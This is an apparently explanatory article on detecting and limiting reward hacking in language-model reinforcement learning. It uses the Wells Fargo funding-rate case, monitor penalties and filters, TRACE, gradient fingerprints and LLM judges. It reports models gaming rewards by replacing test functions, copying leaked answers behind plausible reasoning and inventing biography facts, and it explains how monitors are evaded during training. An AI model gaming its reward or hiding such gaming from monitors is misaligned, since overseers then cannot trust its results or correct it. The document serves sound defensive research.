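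Finally, the team has to measure again, because a sensible fix can make the gaming worse. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The company added a rule against words containing the letter "v", including "silver", but the model exploited the hidden reward even more. The rule had made the visible task harder, so the hidden reward became easier to earn by comparison. Telling the model not to write about metals also sped up the gaming, which rose sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. The same instruction had a similar but smaller effect on a model with three billion parameters. These were small models in an artificial task, so larger ones may respond differently.

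One clean run after a repair is not enough evidence that it worked, since the start of gaming varies between runs with identical settings. Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the typical onset in five others with the same settings, and the average error was 24%. If gaming appeared at step 200 before a repair and at step 240 in a single run afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance.

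After the repair, the team should record a new baseline and repeat the positive control, since the repair may also have affected the tripwire. The team can also make CUSUM temporarily more sensitive by starting the total at h/2 instead of zero. With the settings used earlier, this reduces the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 values to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 values to 430.

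## What happens when the statistic becomes a target

Once a tripwire has detected real gaming, a team may want to act on it automatically, by subtracting reward from flagged rollouts or tying a bonus to the statistic. Either change rewards the optimizer for moving the statistic, which may be easier than giving up the gaming strategy, so Goodhart's law then applies to the tripwire too. Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, had this problem with a statistic it used to measure sales quality.

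### Wells Fargo's funding rate

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of the bank's independent directors on the scandal. The optimized metric was the number of products sold, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Managers ranked branches and regions by sales, and employees' bonuses and promotions depended heavily on the same numbers. In early 2012, a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one with 13 could earn $800.

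In 2002, the division that ran the branches began to track whether customers put money into their new accounts. Its statistic was the Rolling Funding Rate:

funding rate = new accounts with more than a minimal deposit / all new checking and savings accounts

People who want an account usually put money in it, so the share of new accounts that receive a deposit should fall when staff open accounts that nobody wants. It can also fall for innocent reasons, such as customers changing their minds. The bank could calculate it from ordinary account records, without relying on anyone's judgement.

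From 2010, district managers had to reach a funding rate of 85% or risk a cut in incentive pay. Managers soon began to treat the minimum as a target. The regional leader in Arizona told a district manager to keep branches within an 87.5% guideline, and mentioned the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Under that guideline, a branch with 1,000 new accounts could leave 125 of them empty.

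One service manager admitted faking deposits because the bank required $100 in a new account before it gave the banker credit for the sale. Some employees moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one, or briefly deposited their own, so that the customer seemed to have funded it. This practice, called simulated funding, took almost no effort or money, so the funding rate was very easy to game.

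The accounting firm PwC later searched the accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015. It identified 1,534,280 that might have been unauthorized and funded in this way. The directors' analysts did not test these cases independently.

Customer surveys had the same weakness. Bankers could earn bonuses for good survey results, and some entered false phone numbers so the bank could not reach customers who might not give a perfect score. In a 2015 email, the chief executive wrote that about 1% of staff lost their jobs for gaming the system, about two-thirds of them for "gaming the monitoring of the system". He meant this as reassurance, but it suggests that the checks had become targets too.

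### What the rate still revealed

Despite the faked deposits, the falling funding rate was still a clear warning sign. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to about 77% in September 2012, and to about 71% in Florida. By then the overall rate was eight percentage points below the district managers' 2010 target, so the pay condition had not stopped the decline. Every year from 2008, the rate was also lower than the monthly average in January, when the bank ran a sales campaign with higher daily targets.

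The unfunded accounts that PwC found barely changed the bank's headline metric, cross-sell, which was the average number of products per customer household. Removing them all would have lowered it by at most 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14 at the end of 2013.

Senior managers knew about the low-quality accounts and tolerated them. They called unwanted and unused products "slippage" and worried that stricter rules would also reduce good sales. Many witnesses said the executive responsible for sales goals thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to gain one good one. The statistic had revealed the problem, but the managers who could have acted on it did not want to change the sales targets.

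Los Angeles is harder to interpret. Together with Orange County, it had more potential cases of simulated funding than any other region. Its funding rate was below the bank's average until 2009 and consistently above it afterwards. Faked deposits do not seem to explain the improvement, because Wells Fargo's directors report that the trends stayed the same when analysts removed the potentially simulated accounts from the data.

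This is evidence against faking as the main explanation, but does not rule it out. PwC's search covered only accounts opened from May 2011, and removing an account lowers the rate less than counting it as unfunded does. Suppose 90 of 100 new accounts have deposits, for a reported rate of 90%, and ten of those deposits are fake. Removing the ten accounts gives 80/90, or 89%, whereas counting them as unfunded gives 80%.

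By the end of 2013, ordinary bankers' pay depended on the funding rate too, and the bank had tied district managers' pay to a report card that combined the rate with other signs of quality, such as whether customers had signed for their accounts. The funding rate then rose to above 95% by 2016. Some of this improvement was probably real, because the bank had reduced its sales goals and the number of potentially simulated accounts fell steadily after the third quarter of 2013.

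In January 2025, however, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the division's former risk officer $10 million. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* concludes that the record does not show a decrease in misconduct from 2013 to 2016, and it lists the report card among the ineffective controls. A high funding rate was therefore weaker evidence of honest selling in 2016 than it would have been before the bank paid people to achieve it.

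The Comptroller also found that the risk officer had failed to tell examiners which thresholds the bank used in its monitoring for misconduct. Without the threshold, nobody can interpret the number of people flagged. For example, a bank with 50,000 employees that investigates the 0.1% with the most suspicious transfers will flag 50 people, whether 100 or 10,000 are faking deposits. If the bank instead sets the threshold from honest cases, the number of flags can rise with the amount of gaming.

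### Should pay depend on every useful signal?

A well-known result in economics seems to support what Wells Fargo did. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström studied an employer who can see a worker's output x but not the worker's effort a. The employer may also see another signal y, such as the funding rate. Holmström proved that pay should depend on y whenever it provides information about effort that x does not. This is called the informativeness principle. In his model, the best pay w satisfies:

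1/u′(w) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

Here u′(w) is the value of one more dollar to the worker, and λ and μ are constants. The function f gives the probability of each combination of output and signal, and fₐ is the rate at which that probability changes as effort increases. The worker should therefore earn more for results that extra effort makes more likely. If careful bankers have more funded accounts, a banker with ten sales and ten deposits should earn more than one with ten sales and five deposits. The extra signal also makes the bonus depend less on luck.

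The calculation requires the employer to know how the signal depends on what the worker does. A bank might estimate this from years in which nobody was paid for deposits. Once it starts paying for them, bankers can fake deposits without making any more effort to sell useful accounts, so the old data make the rate look more informative than it is. The bank should include faking in its model and give the rate less weight, or none, but to do so it would have to predict how much faking its own bonus will cause.

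*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines a different response, which is to hide how much each signal counts. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. A worker who knows the exact pay formula can concentrate on whichever task pays best for the least effort. Under an opaque scheme, the worker knows that one task will count for more, but not which one.

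A simplified example shows why this can help. A worker has ten hours and can produce 1.1 units an hour on task A or 1 unit an hour on task B. After the work is done, a coin toss decides which task pays $9 a unit and which pays $1.

| Hours on A and B | Pay if A counts more | Pay if B counts more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | $99.00 | $11.00 | $55.00 |
| 5 and 5 | $54.50 | $50.50 | $52.50 |

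Doing only task A pays slightly more on average, but a worker who dislikes risk may prefer to split the time evenly and guarantee at least $50.50. But the scheme exposes workers to more risk for the effort it produces, and the employer may have to compensate them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that opacity is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done together, the worker has only a weak preference between them, and the worker strongly dislikes risk. It also helps if the errors in measuring the two tasks are small or highly correlated.

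This argument does not transfer directly to AI training. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm increases average reward without penalizing risk, so in the example it would choose task A. If developers drew the weights at random for each rollout, training would respond to roughly the average of the weights. Developers have to leave a statistic out of the reward altogether to keep it from shaping a model's behaviour.

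### Penalties and filters during training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what happens when developers use a detector during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off, in three environments with known loopholes:

- Coding: the model earned 3 points if its program passed the tests and 0.5 if the program compiled. It could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests.
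- Medical chat: it earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested.
- Biographies: it earned points for the number of factual claims, the share that a Wikipedia article supported, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, which made it profitable to invent facts.

The team ran each setting ten times with different random seeds, for 400 training steps in the first two environments and 200 in the third. Their detectors, which they call monitors, were an LLM judge and a probe that reads the model's internal activity. For comparison, they also used the correct labels and copies with 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random.

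They used the monitors mainly to penalize or screen flagged rollouts. A penalty subtracts reward from the rollout, whereas screening removes it from the calculation that updates the model. The difference matters because the training method compares rollouts on the same problem and reinforces those with above-average reward. Suppose one honest program passes and earns 3.5 points, two honest programs fail and earn 0.5 each, and a fourth rollout cheats and earns 3.5. A 3-point penalty drops the cheating rollout to 0.5, below the new average of 1.25, so training makes cheating less likely. With screening, training compares only the other three rollouts and gets no direct signal that cheating is bad.

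Screening can fail even with perfect labels. In the coding environment, cheating still took over in four of ten runs. The labels marked a rollout as cheating only if it replaced the test function and did not also solve the problem. Rollouts that did both stayed in the training data, so the replacement behavior could still spread. A syntax-tree check that flagged every replacement would have caught those rollouts too.

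Most coding runs still ended in cheating with the LLM judge or the probe as a penalty. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Two LLM judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, both classified about 85% of a fixed set of examples correctly. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B, and they cheated less.

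Wong and colleagues then used these findings to design better monitors for the other two environments. They lowered the alarm threshold, replaced some hard training problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In the medical environment, this reduced the cheating rate by about 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The next table shows the average scores for biographies on a scale from 0 to 1.

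| Training | Number of claims | Share of claims supported | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole removed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The improved judge prevented the model from filling its biographies with invented facts. Removing the loophole only required counting the number of claims once instead of twice, and it led to considerably more accurate biographies than the best monitor did.

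The improved probe reduced cheating on biographies by only 9 points. This is one reason to be cautious about the conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which reports that cheating fell from 70–100% to 0%. The fuller version of the paper reports only that some interventions brought cheating down to its level before training.

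Other experiments have had more success with penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses the same model on similar coding and medical tasks. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase cheating, although results varied between runs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests penalties on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had already learned to cheat from its fine-tuning data. Penalties reduced cheating to below 20% of rollouts while performance on the real task kept improving, and larger penalties worked better.

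In the same experiments, cheating stayed near zero throughout training when the fine-tuning data was filtered before reinforcement learning began. Unlike the screening described above, this filter ran only once, so the model had no chance to adapt to it. Filtering works only if the team can recognize the bad examples in advance and the model doesn't later learn the strategy on its own.

All these tests used fairly small models and gaming strategies that the researchers could label. In a real training run, the gaming may take several forms, and there may be no correct labels to check the monitor against.

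### How large a penalty has to be

Simple arithmetic explains part of these results. Let R be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty and F the small reward for code that compiles. An honest attempt succeeds with probability q, and a gaming attempt always passes. The monitor flags a share s of gaming attempts and a share f of honest ones. The average rewards are:

honest attempt: F + qR − fP

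gaming attempt: F + R − sP

Honest work pays better if:

P(s − f) > R(1 − q)

In the coding environment, R and P were both 3 and F was 0.5. When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90%-accurate monitor, an honest attempt would earn 1.25 on average and a gaming attempt would earn 0.8. The next table applies the condition to four of their monitors, using the error rates measured before training.

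| Monitor | Gaming flagged (s) | Honest work flagged (f) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with 10% flipped | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| LLM judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.02 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.57 |
| Labels with 30% flipped | 70% | 30% | 1.63 |

The team's standard penalty was 1 × R, which by this calculation was large enough only for the first monitor and just too small for the LLM judge. Error rates are only part of the explanation, because the randomly flipped labels (last row) should have been the least effective of the four but suppressed cheating at least as well as the judge and the probe. The calculation also assumes that s and f stay the same during training. That is true of random errors but not of a real monitor's errors, because training against a monitor can remove the signal it detects and leave the behaviour.

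A larger penalty reduces the reward for gaming, but it also makes satisfying the monitor a larger part of what the model is trained to do. When the team halved the penalty, it did not reduce cheating. When they doubled it and made it proportional to the monitor's score, so that even mildly suspicious answers lost points, the model stopped giving correct answers in 40% of runs.

Raising q also makes honest work more attractive. Without a monitor, cheating took over in every run on a hard problem set, where the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%. Cheating still earned more reward than honest work on the easier set, but the model found more correct answers to learn from before it discovered the loophole.

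### Choosing what to do with a statistic

A team with a useful statistic can use it as a penalty when calculating rewards or pay, set a limit on it, use it to filter cases, or only log it. The best choice depends on how closely the statistic is tied to the behaviour and how often it flags honest cases.

| Use of the statistic | When it is defensible | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The measured quantity is itself unwanted | Honest cases that are flagged lose reward |
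| Hard limit | No honest case can cross it | Cases just inside the limit can still be gamed |
| Filter | Some false alarms are acceptable and there are plenty of cases | Related behaviour stays in the data |
| Held out | The statistic is only a sign of gaming | It changes nothing until somebody acts on it |

A penalty is easiest to justify when the designers would want less of the measured quantity even if nobody were gaming the metric. The overlong lists in the emotion-recognition example were a nuisance in themselves, so a length penalty improved the answers directly. An empty bank account, by contrast, does little harm and matters mainly as a sign that the customer didn't want it. Paying staff for deposits encouraged them to get money into unwanted accounts, which removed that sign.

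A hard limit works best when it comes from physics or from the definition of the task. For example, evaluators can reject any GPU kernel time that is faster than the hardware limit, and this doesn't discourage honest work. A kernel that games the timing can still pass if its measured time is slower than the limit, but its false speedup is then smaller. The check works only if the calculated limit allows for legitimate shortcuts.

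A limit on a correlate, a statistic that tends to change when gaming occurs, has no such guarantee. For example, a team that rejects every answer above 300 words to prevent padding loses some good long answers and still accepts padded ones of 299 words. The 87.5% guideline in Arizona was a limit of this kind, and managers treated it as permission to leave some accounts unfunded.

*IR³* (2026) proposes a compromise between a penalty and a limit. The developers set a ceiling for the average amount of measured hacking, and the training algorithm raises the penalty when measured hacking is above the ceiling and lowers it when it is below. The developers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. However, the algorithm controls only the hacking it can measure, so a falling penalty may mean either that the hacking has stopped or that the measurement has stopped working.

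Filtering harms honest cases less than a penalty does. Penalizing a correct answer by mistake makes the model less likely to produce it again, while filtering it out only wastes it. A team can therefore use a lower alarm threshold for a filter. But if the filter removes half of all rollouts, the model learns from only half as many, and any gamed rollouts the filter misses make up a larger share of what remains.

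### Keeping a statistic held out

If a team does put one statistic into the reward, it should leave out at least one other that responds to the same gaming strategy. Suppose a bank starts paying for funded accounts, and the funding rate rises from 80% to 95%. If the share of new accounts that customers still use after three months also rises, the improvement is probably real. If it stays at 75%, the bank should check where the deposits came from.

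Wells Fargo had the records to do something like this. Its managers had received data showing that many accounts at some locations held money only briefly. The directors' analysts later separated transactions started by customers from those started by the bank. Either statistic could have revealed deposits made only to satisfy the funding rule.

The two statistics should measure different consequences of the gaming. For three of the coding runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, Wong and colleagues also tested three LLM judges that were not used in training. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30–34%. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a second judge is a poor substitute for a different kind of evidence. In this environment, a check for a replaced test function would have been more independent than another model reading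 the same text.

A statistic left out of the reward still becomes a target if people use it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains ten versions that all game the metric equally often, and keeps the one with the lowest flag rate. If the measured rates vary by chance and follow a normal distribution, the lowest will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The chosen version will look cleaner than the others even though it games the metric just as often. The team can avoid this error by measuring the chosen version again on new rollouts.

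If the versions differ in how they game the metric, choosing the one with the lowest flag rate favours versions whose gaming the statistic misses, even when the rates come from fresh rollouts. The team should choose a version with one statistic and check it with another that it has not used for training or selection. It should also record each time it changes the training because of the held-out statistic, since after many such changes the statistic is no longer really held out.

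## Gaming that cheap statistics miss

A tripwire can stay within its baseline range while a model games its metric. Perhaps nobody identified the strategy, so nobody logged a statistic for it. The outputs may look ordinary on every surface measure, such as length or repetition, or they may differ from honest work only in meaning, which a short program can't assess.

### A case of each

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted loopholes in training tasks to study gaming that is hard to see. In one experiment, the program that scored maths answers accepted either the correct number or any negative number. Some models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Counting negative answers would have revealed this with almost no effort, but a team that didn't know about the loophole would have had no reason to count them.

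In another experiment, the correct answer appeared at the start of each problem, disguised as its ID number. Models learned to copy it while writing plausible working. One model calculated that a horse moving around a chessboard could earn 2 carrots, then gave the answer as 0, the number in front of the problem. Checking against an answer key would not have exposed the copying, because the final answer was correct.

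Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used the same set-up and compared the average length of gaming and honest responses:

| Training step | Words, gaming | Words, honest | Sentences, gaming | Sentences, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 299 | 288 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 282 | 292 | 26.6 | 28.2 |

The gaming responses were about 4% longer at step 5 and 3% shorter at step 10, so length was not a useful warning sign. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also found that reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly whether or not a model was gaming. Neither comparison covers repetition, compression or the other text statistics a team might log.

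Some gaming differs from honest work only in meaning. Wang, Pham and colleagues also trained a model on multiple-choice logic puzzles, where it could guess the right option and attach an argument that didn't support it. Valid and invalid arguments can have the same length, vocabulary and layout, so the researchers had GPT-5 judge which responses were sound. Wong and colleagues studied biographies with invented facts, which are hard to detect for the same reason: a false date of birth looks just like a true one.

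### How early the model can earn the reward

A model that copies an answer has it before doing any of the reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used this to build a detection method called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which works as follows:

1. Cut the model's written reasoning at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, several times.
3. Calculate the share of these answers that earn the reward.
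4. Plot this share against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve (AUC) as the score.

The table shows two invented responses, with five forced answers at each cut.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area between two neighbouring cuts is the distance between them, 0.25, times the average of the two values:

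honest response: 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.275

copied answer: 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975

The threshold is the model's average score before training. If that score is 0.35, only the copied answer raises an alarm. The method also detects the minus-sign strategy, because once a model has learned the strategy, it gives negative answers at every cut and earns the reward each time.

In one test, TRACE detected a model's use of leaked solutions better than LLM judges that read the full reasoning. The three-billion-parameter model answered problems with and without the leaked solutions. On maths, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter judge levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter judge stayed below 0.1. The judge did so badly because the model wrote convincing explanations for programs it had copied.

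TRACE doesn't require anyone to name the strategy, but it assumes that gaming is quicker than honest work. A model that solves an easy problem honestly can also score close to 1 if it reaches the answer immediately and then explains it at length. If training makes a model reason longer than it needs to, scores rise generally, and the paper suggests measuring this effect on problems known to have no loopholes. If the model already copied answers before training, the threshold would be too high.

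TRACE also fails when there is no reasoning to cut. In one programming experiment, any program containing the word "else" earned full reward, and the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning. Counting the words before the program would have revealed this immediately.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to use TRACE to find a loophole. They grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the ID numbers as the loophole. It failed when the groups were based on an LLM judge's verdicts instead. But the researchers had already told the model that gaming cases typically had hints at the start of the question. The result is good evidence that TRACE separates gaming from non-gaming responses, but weak evidence that the procedure can find a loophole nobody suspects.

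Once somebody suspects the ID number, a counterfactual test is simpler. The team replaces the number with a wrong one and reruns the model. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the model was probably relying on the number. This takes one extra rollout, compared with the 25 forced answers in the example above.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues looked for gaming in the model's internal computations. For each response, they calculated a gradient, which describes how to change the model's weights to make that response more likely. They expected copied and reasoned answers to produce different gradients even when the text looked similar.

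A full gradient has billions of entries, so the researchers calculated it only for a small set of trainable weights, which they added to the five layers where the network's internal representation changed most. They compressed each response's gradient to 1,024 numbers, called its fingerprint, and sorted the fingerprints into two clusters. They then used a strong language model in place of a human expert to judge which cluster contained the gaming, based on the 16 most typical responses in each.

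The next table compares F1 scores on the maths problems with leaked answers. All the methods except fingerprints and text embeddings use the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about.

| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Clustered hidden states | Clustered text embeddings | Classifier on hidden states |
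|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The classifier in the last column stayed near 50%, but this is not evidence about cheap statistics because the classifier never used length, repetition or any other surface feature. The result may also be weak evidence about hidden states, because until step 20 the classifier did worse than clustering the same data without labels, even though it was trained on labelled examples.

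In the early steps, TRACE reached at most 0.53 on these problems and an LLM judge at most 0.43. On the logic puzzles, fingerprints scored about 0.8, TRACE 0.6 and the judge 0.4. The fingerprint method had some extra help from a language model, which had inspected examples from each cluster.

The collapse at step 20 came when 92% of responses involved gaming. The clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it no longer separated the few honest responses from the rest. F1 is also hard to compare across steps when the mix changes this much. If gaming counts as the positive class, flagging every response at step 20 would give an F1 of about 0.96.

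The inspection step can also miss gaming. On programming tasks, the language model labeled 94–100% of the sampled responses in the "honest" cluster as honest, but counterfactual tests showed that only 55–59% of the cluster was honest. Comparing the two clusters still identified the right one, because the other had a much lower honest share on both measures.

The fingerprints also helped the researchers choose responses for further training. They took a model that had begun to copy leaked answers and fine-tuned it on responses that appeared honest. Its maths accuracy, counting only answers that didn't depend on the leaked number, rose from 30.5% to 37.1%. Selecting responses with TRACE gave 35.0%, and selecting them at random gave 32.0%. A model trained without leaked answers reached 48.4%, so filtering recovered only part of the loss.

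The paper reports an average runtime of 2.8 minutes per response, which seems slow for a single gradient. At that rate, checking 100,000 rollouts one after another would take more than six months.

### LLM judges on many kinds of gaming

An LLM judge can assess the meaning of a response without access to the model's weights. *RH-Detect* compares six judges on 5,021 responses from six public datasets. Each judge read the task and the response, then estimated the probability of gaming. The table shows the five judges that covered all six datasets. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen gaming response a higher estimate than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

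| Judge | AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Accuracy, long tool-use records | Accuracy, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on the other responses. The records also differed in their tasks, their types of gaming and how people labelled them, so length may not be the cause. They still resemble the work many agents now do.

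These results look much better than those of the judges in the TRACE experiments, partly because the gaming in many of the datasets is visible in the text. The same four judges correctly classified 98–100% of responses in the category where a model might rewrite the code that calculates its reward. A file hash or syntax-tree check could also catch many of those cases. When a model copies a leaked answer and writes plausible working, the judge has much less evidence to use.

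Removing the model's reasoning from the text the judges read raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller test set. A team that changes how it prepares its logs should therefore remeasure its judge's accuracy.

A judge trained on labelled examples can score well on similar examples but fail on other kinds. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5-4B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on other multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on open-ended responses. A team that trains its own judge should test it on a dataset it was not trained on.

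### Anomaly detection and stress tests

Another approach is to look for any unusual behaviour. In 2022, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting a gaming policy by comparing its behaviour with a trusted policy's, and offered several baseline detectors.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for games, simulated robots and similar tasks. One learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags episodes with many unusual ones. This can reveal a way of gaming the metric that nobody specified beforehand, but it also flags an agent that has found a legitimate new strategy. Two other detectors compare the metric with the true goal, which a team usually can't measure during training.

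Experts labelled 2,156 episodes to test the system. Of the episodes it flagged, 78.4% involved gaming, and it found 81.7% of the gaming episodes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a later version of the same paper, reports the same figures with the same number of episodes for a different method, the evaluator stress test. It is unclear which method the figures describe, so they shouldn't count as two separate results.

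A stress test changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as formatting, and checks that the content stays the same. Suppose a model's average score rises from 60 to 75 during training, then drops to 63 when the team removes the formatting from its answers. If the same edit doesn't change the original model's score, 12 of the 15 points came from formatting. This resembles a test with paired probes, but it uses the trained model's own outputs to show how much of an improvement depends on the metric's weakness.

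The opposite test changes the meaning and checks that the score falls. *RubricRobustness* does this for LLM judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. It reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of an answer, or adds irrelevant text. For example, changing "take this medicine with food" to "do not take this medicine with food" hardly affects the word count but could harm a patient. A team that relies on a judge to catch errors of meaning can use such pairs as positive controls.

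### Estimating exploits before they are common

Ideally, a team would detect gaming while it was still too rare to show up in a sample. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested whether this was possible with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on programming problems with known loopholes and saved copies during training. They estimated how often each copy would exploit loopholes that were not in its training data.

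To produce more exploits, they trained a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. They had the donor reason about a problem and gave the first few words of its reasoning to the original model to continue. Because this makes exploits artificially common, each one has to count for less:

estimated exploit rate = average of (1 if the attempt is an exploit, otherwise 0) × p / q

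Here p is the probability that the original model would write that opening by itself, and q is the probability that the donor would. If the donor writes an opening in 10% of attempts and the original model writes it in 0.01%, each exploit that follows counts as 0.001.

The researchers checked these estimates by running the model many times without the borrowed openings:

| Saved copy (training step) | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
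|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low in the early copies. By step 100, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a true rate. A low estimate therefore can't show that a training run is safe.

Counting words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in a model's reasoning is a simple way to detect gaming, but it would miss most of the early exploits, when a warning would help most. Researchers who searched for such words found none in 62.5% of the 56 exploits at step 15, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at step 44. The early exploits didn't begin with reasoning about loopholes. They looked accidental, and the model seemed to pursue exploits deliberately only later.

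The trend in the estimates was more informative. Computed from only the first few saved copies, it perfectly separated six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% of attempts from ten in which they did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the task much easier. EleutherAI also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the trend would predict gaming in an ordinary training run.

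### When a direct check is enough

Looking inside a model doesn't always help. In a small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic problems such as 25 − 12 − 18. A bug in the scoring program made it also accept the result of adding all the numbers. The model didn't discover the bug by itself, so the researcher printed the wrong result in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, included an example that copied it, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the printed answer every time and its true accuracy had fallen from 0.64 to zero.

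A probe of the model's internal activity separated copied from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe would have been more useful if it could predict copying before the model began to write, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.565, close to chance.

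The researcher then required at least four lines of working, hoping that the model would learn to disguise the copying. Instead, it learned to do the sums, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The model could already do honest work, and it almost never wrote a fake calculation ending in the wrong number, so training had almost no such examples to reinforce. The researcher tested only one small model and ran each experiment once.

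Experiments by Wang, Joshi and colleagues show that disguised copying can emerge. Their leaked answers were correct, so checking the result could not distinguish copying from reasoning. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the copied number was wrong, and anyone could find the error by recalculating the sum. More resource-intensive methods are therefore most useful when gaming produces a correct result in the wrong way, or when nobody can easily check the result.

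### Using cheap checks to direct expensive ones

The table compares what each method needs.

| Method | Extra work per rollout | Needs a named strategy? | Same result if repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | A short calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual test | One more rollout | Yes | Only with fixed sampling |
| TRACE | Several forced answers at each cut | No | Only with fixed sampling |
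| Gradient fingerprint | One gradient, then clustering | No, but somebody must label the clusters | Mostly, if the random settings and labels are fixed |
| LLM judge | One reading of the whole record | No | Can change with the judge or its instructions |
| Stress test | Several edited copies, each scored again | Only the kind of weakness, such as formatting | Depends on who or what edits the copies |
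| EleutherAI's estimate | Extra attempts, plus training a donor model | Yes, with examples | Varies widely when exploits are rare |
| Probe | Very little once trained | Yes, with labelled examples | Yes, for a fixed model and probe |

A team can run the tripwires on every rollout and send only the flagged ones to an expensive check. In the earlier example with 100,000 rollouts, 100 of them gaming, a tripwire flagged 90 gaming rollouts and 999 honest ones. Suppose an LLM judge reads these 1,089 and flags 80% of the gaming rollouts and 3.5% of the honest ones. That leaves 72 correct flags and about 35 false ones. Running the judge on all 100,000 rollouts would produce 80 correct flags and about 3,500 false ones, and would take more than 90 times as much reading.

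This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. An honest response flagged by a repetition count may also look suspicious to a judge, in which case more false flags would remain.

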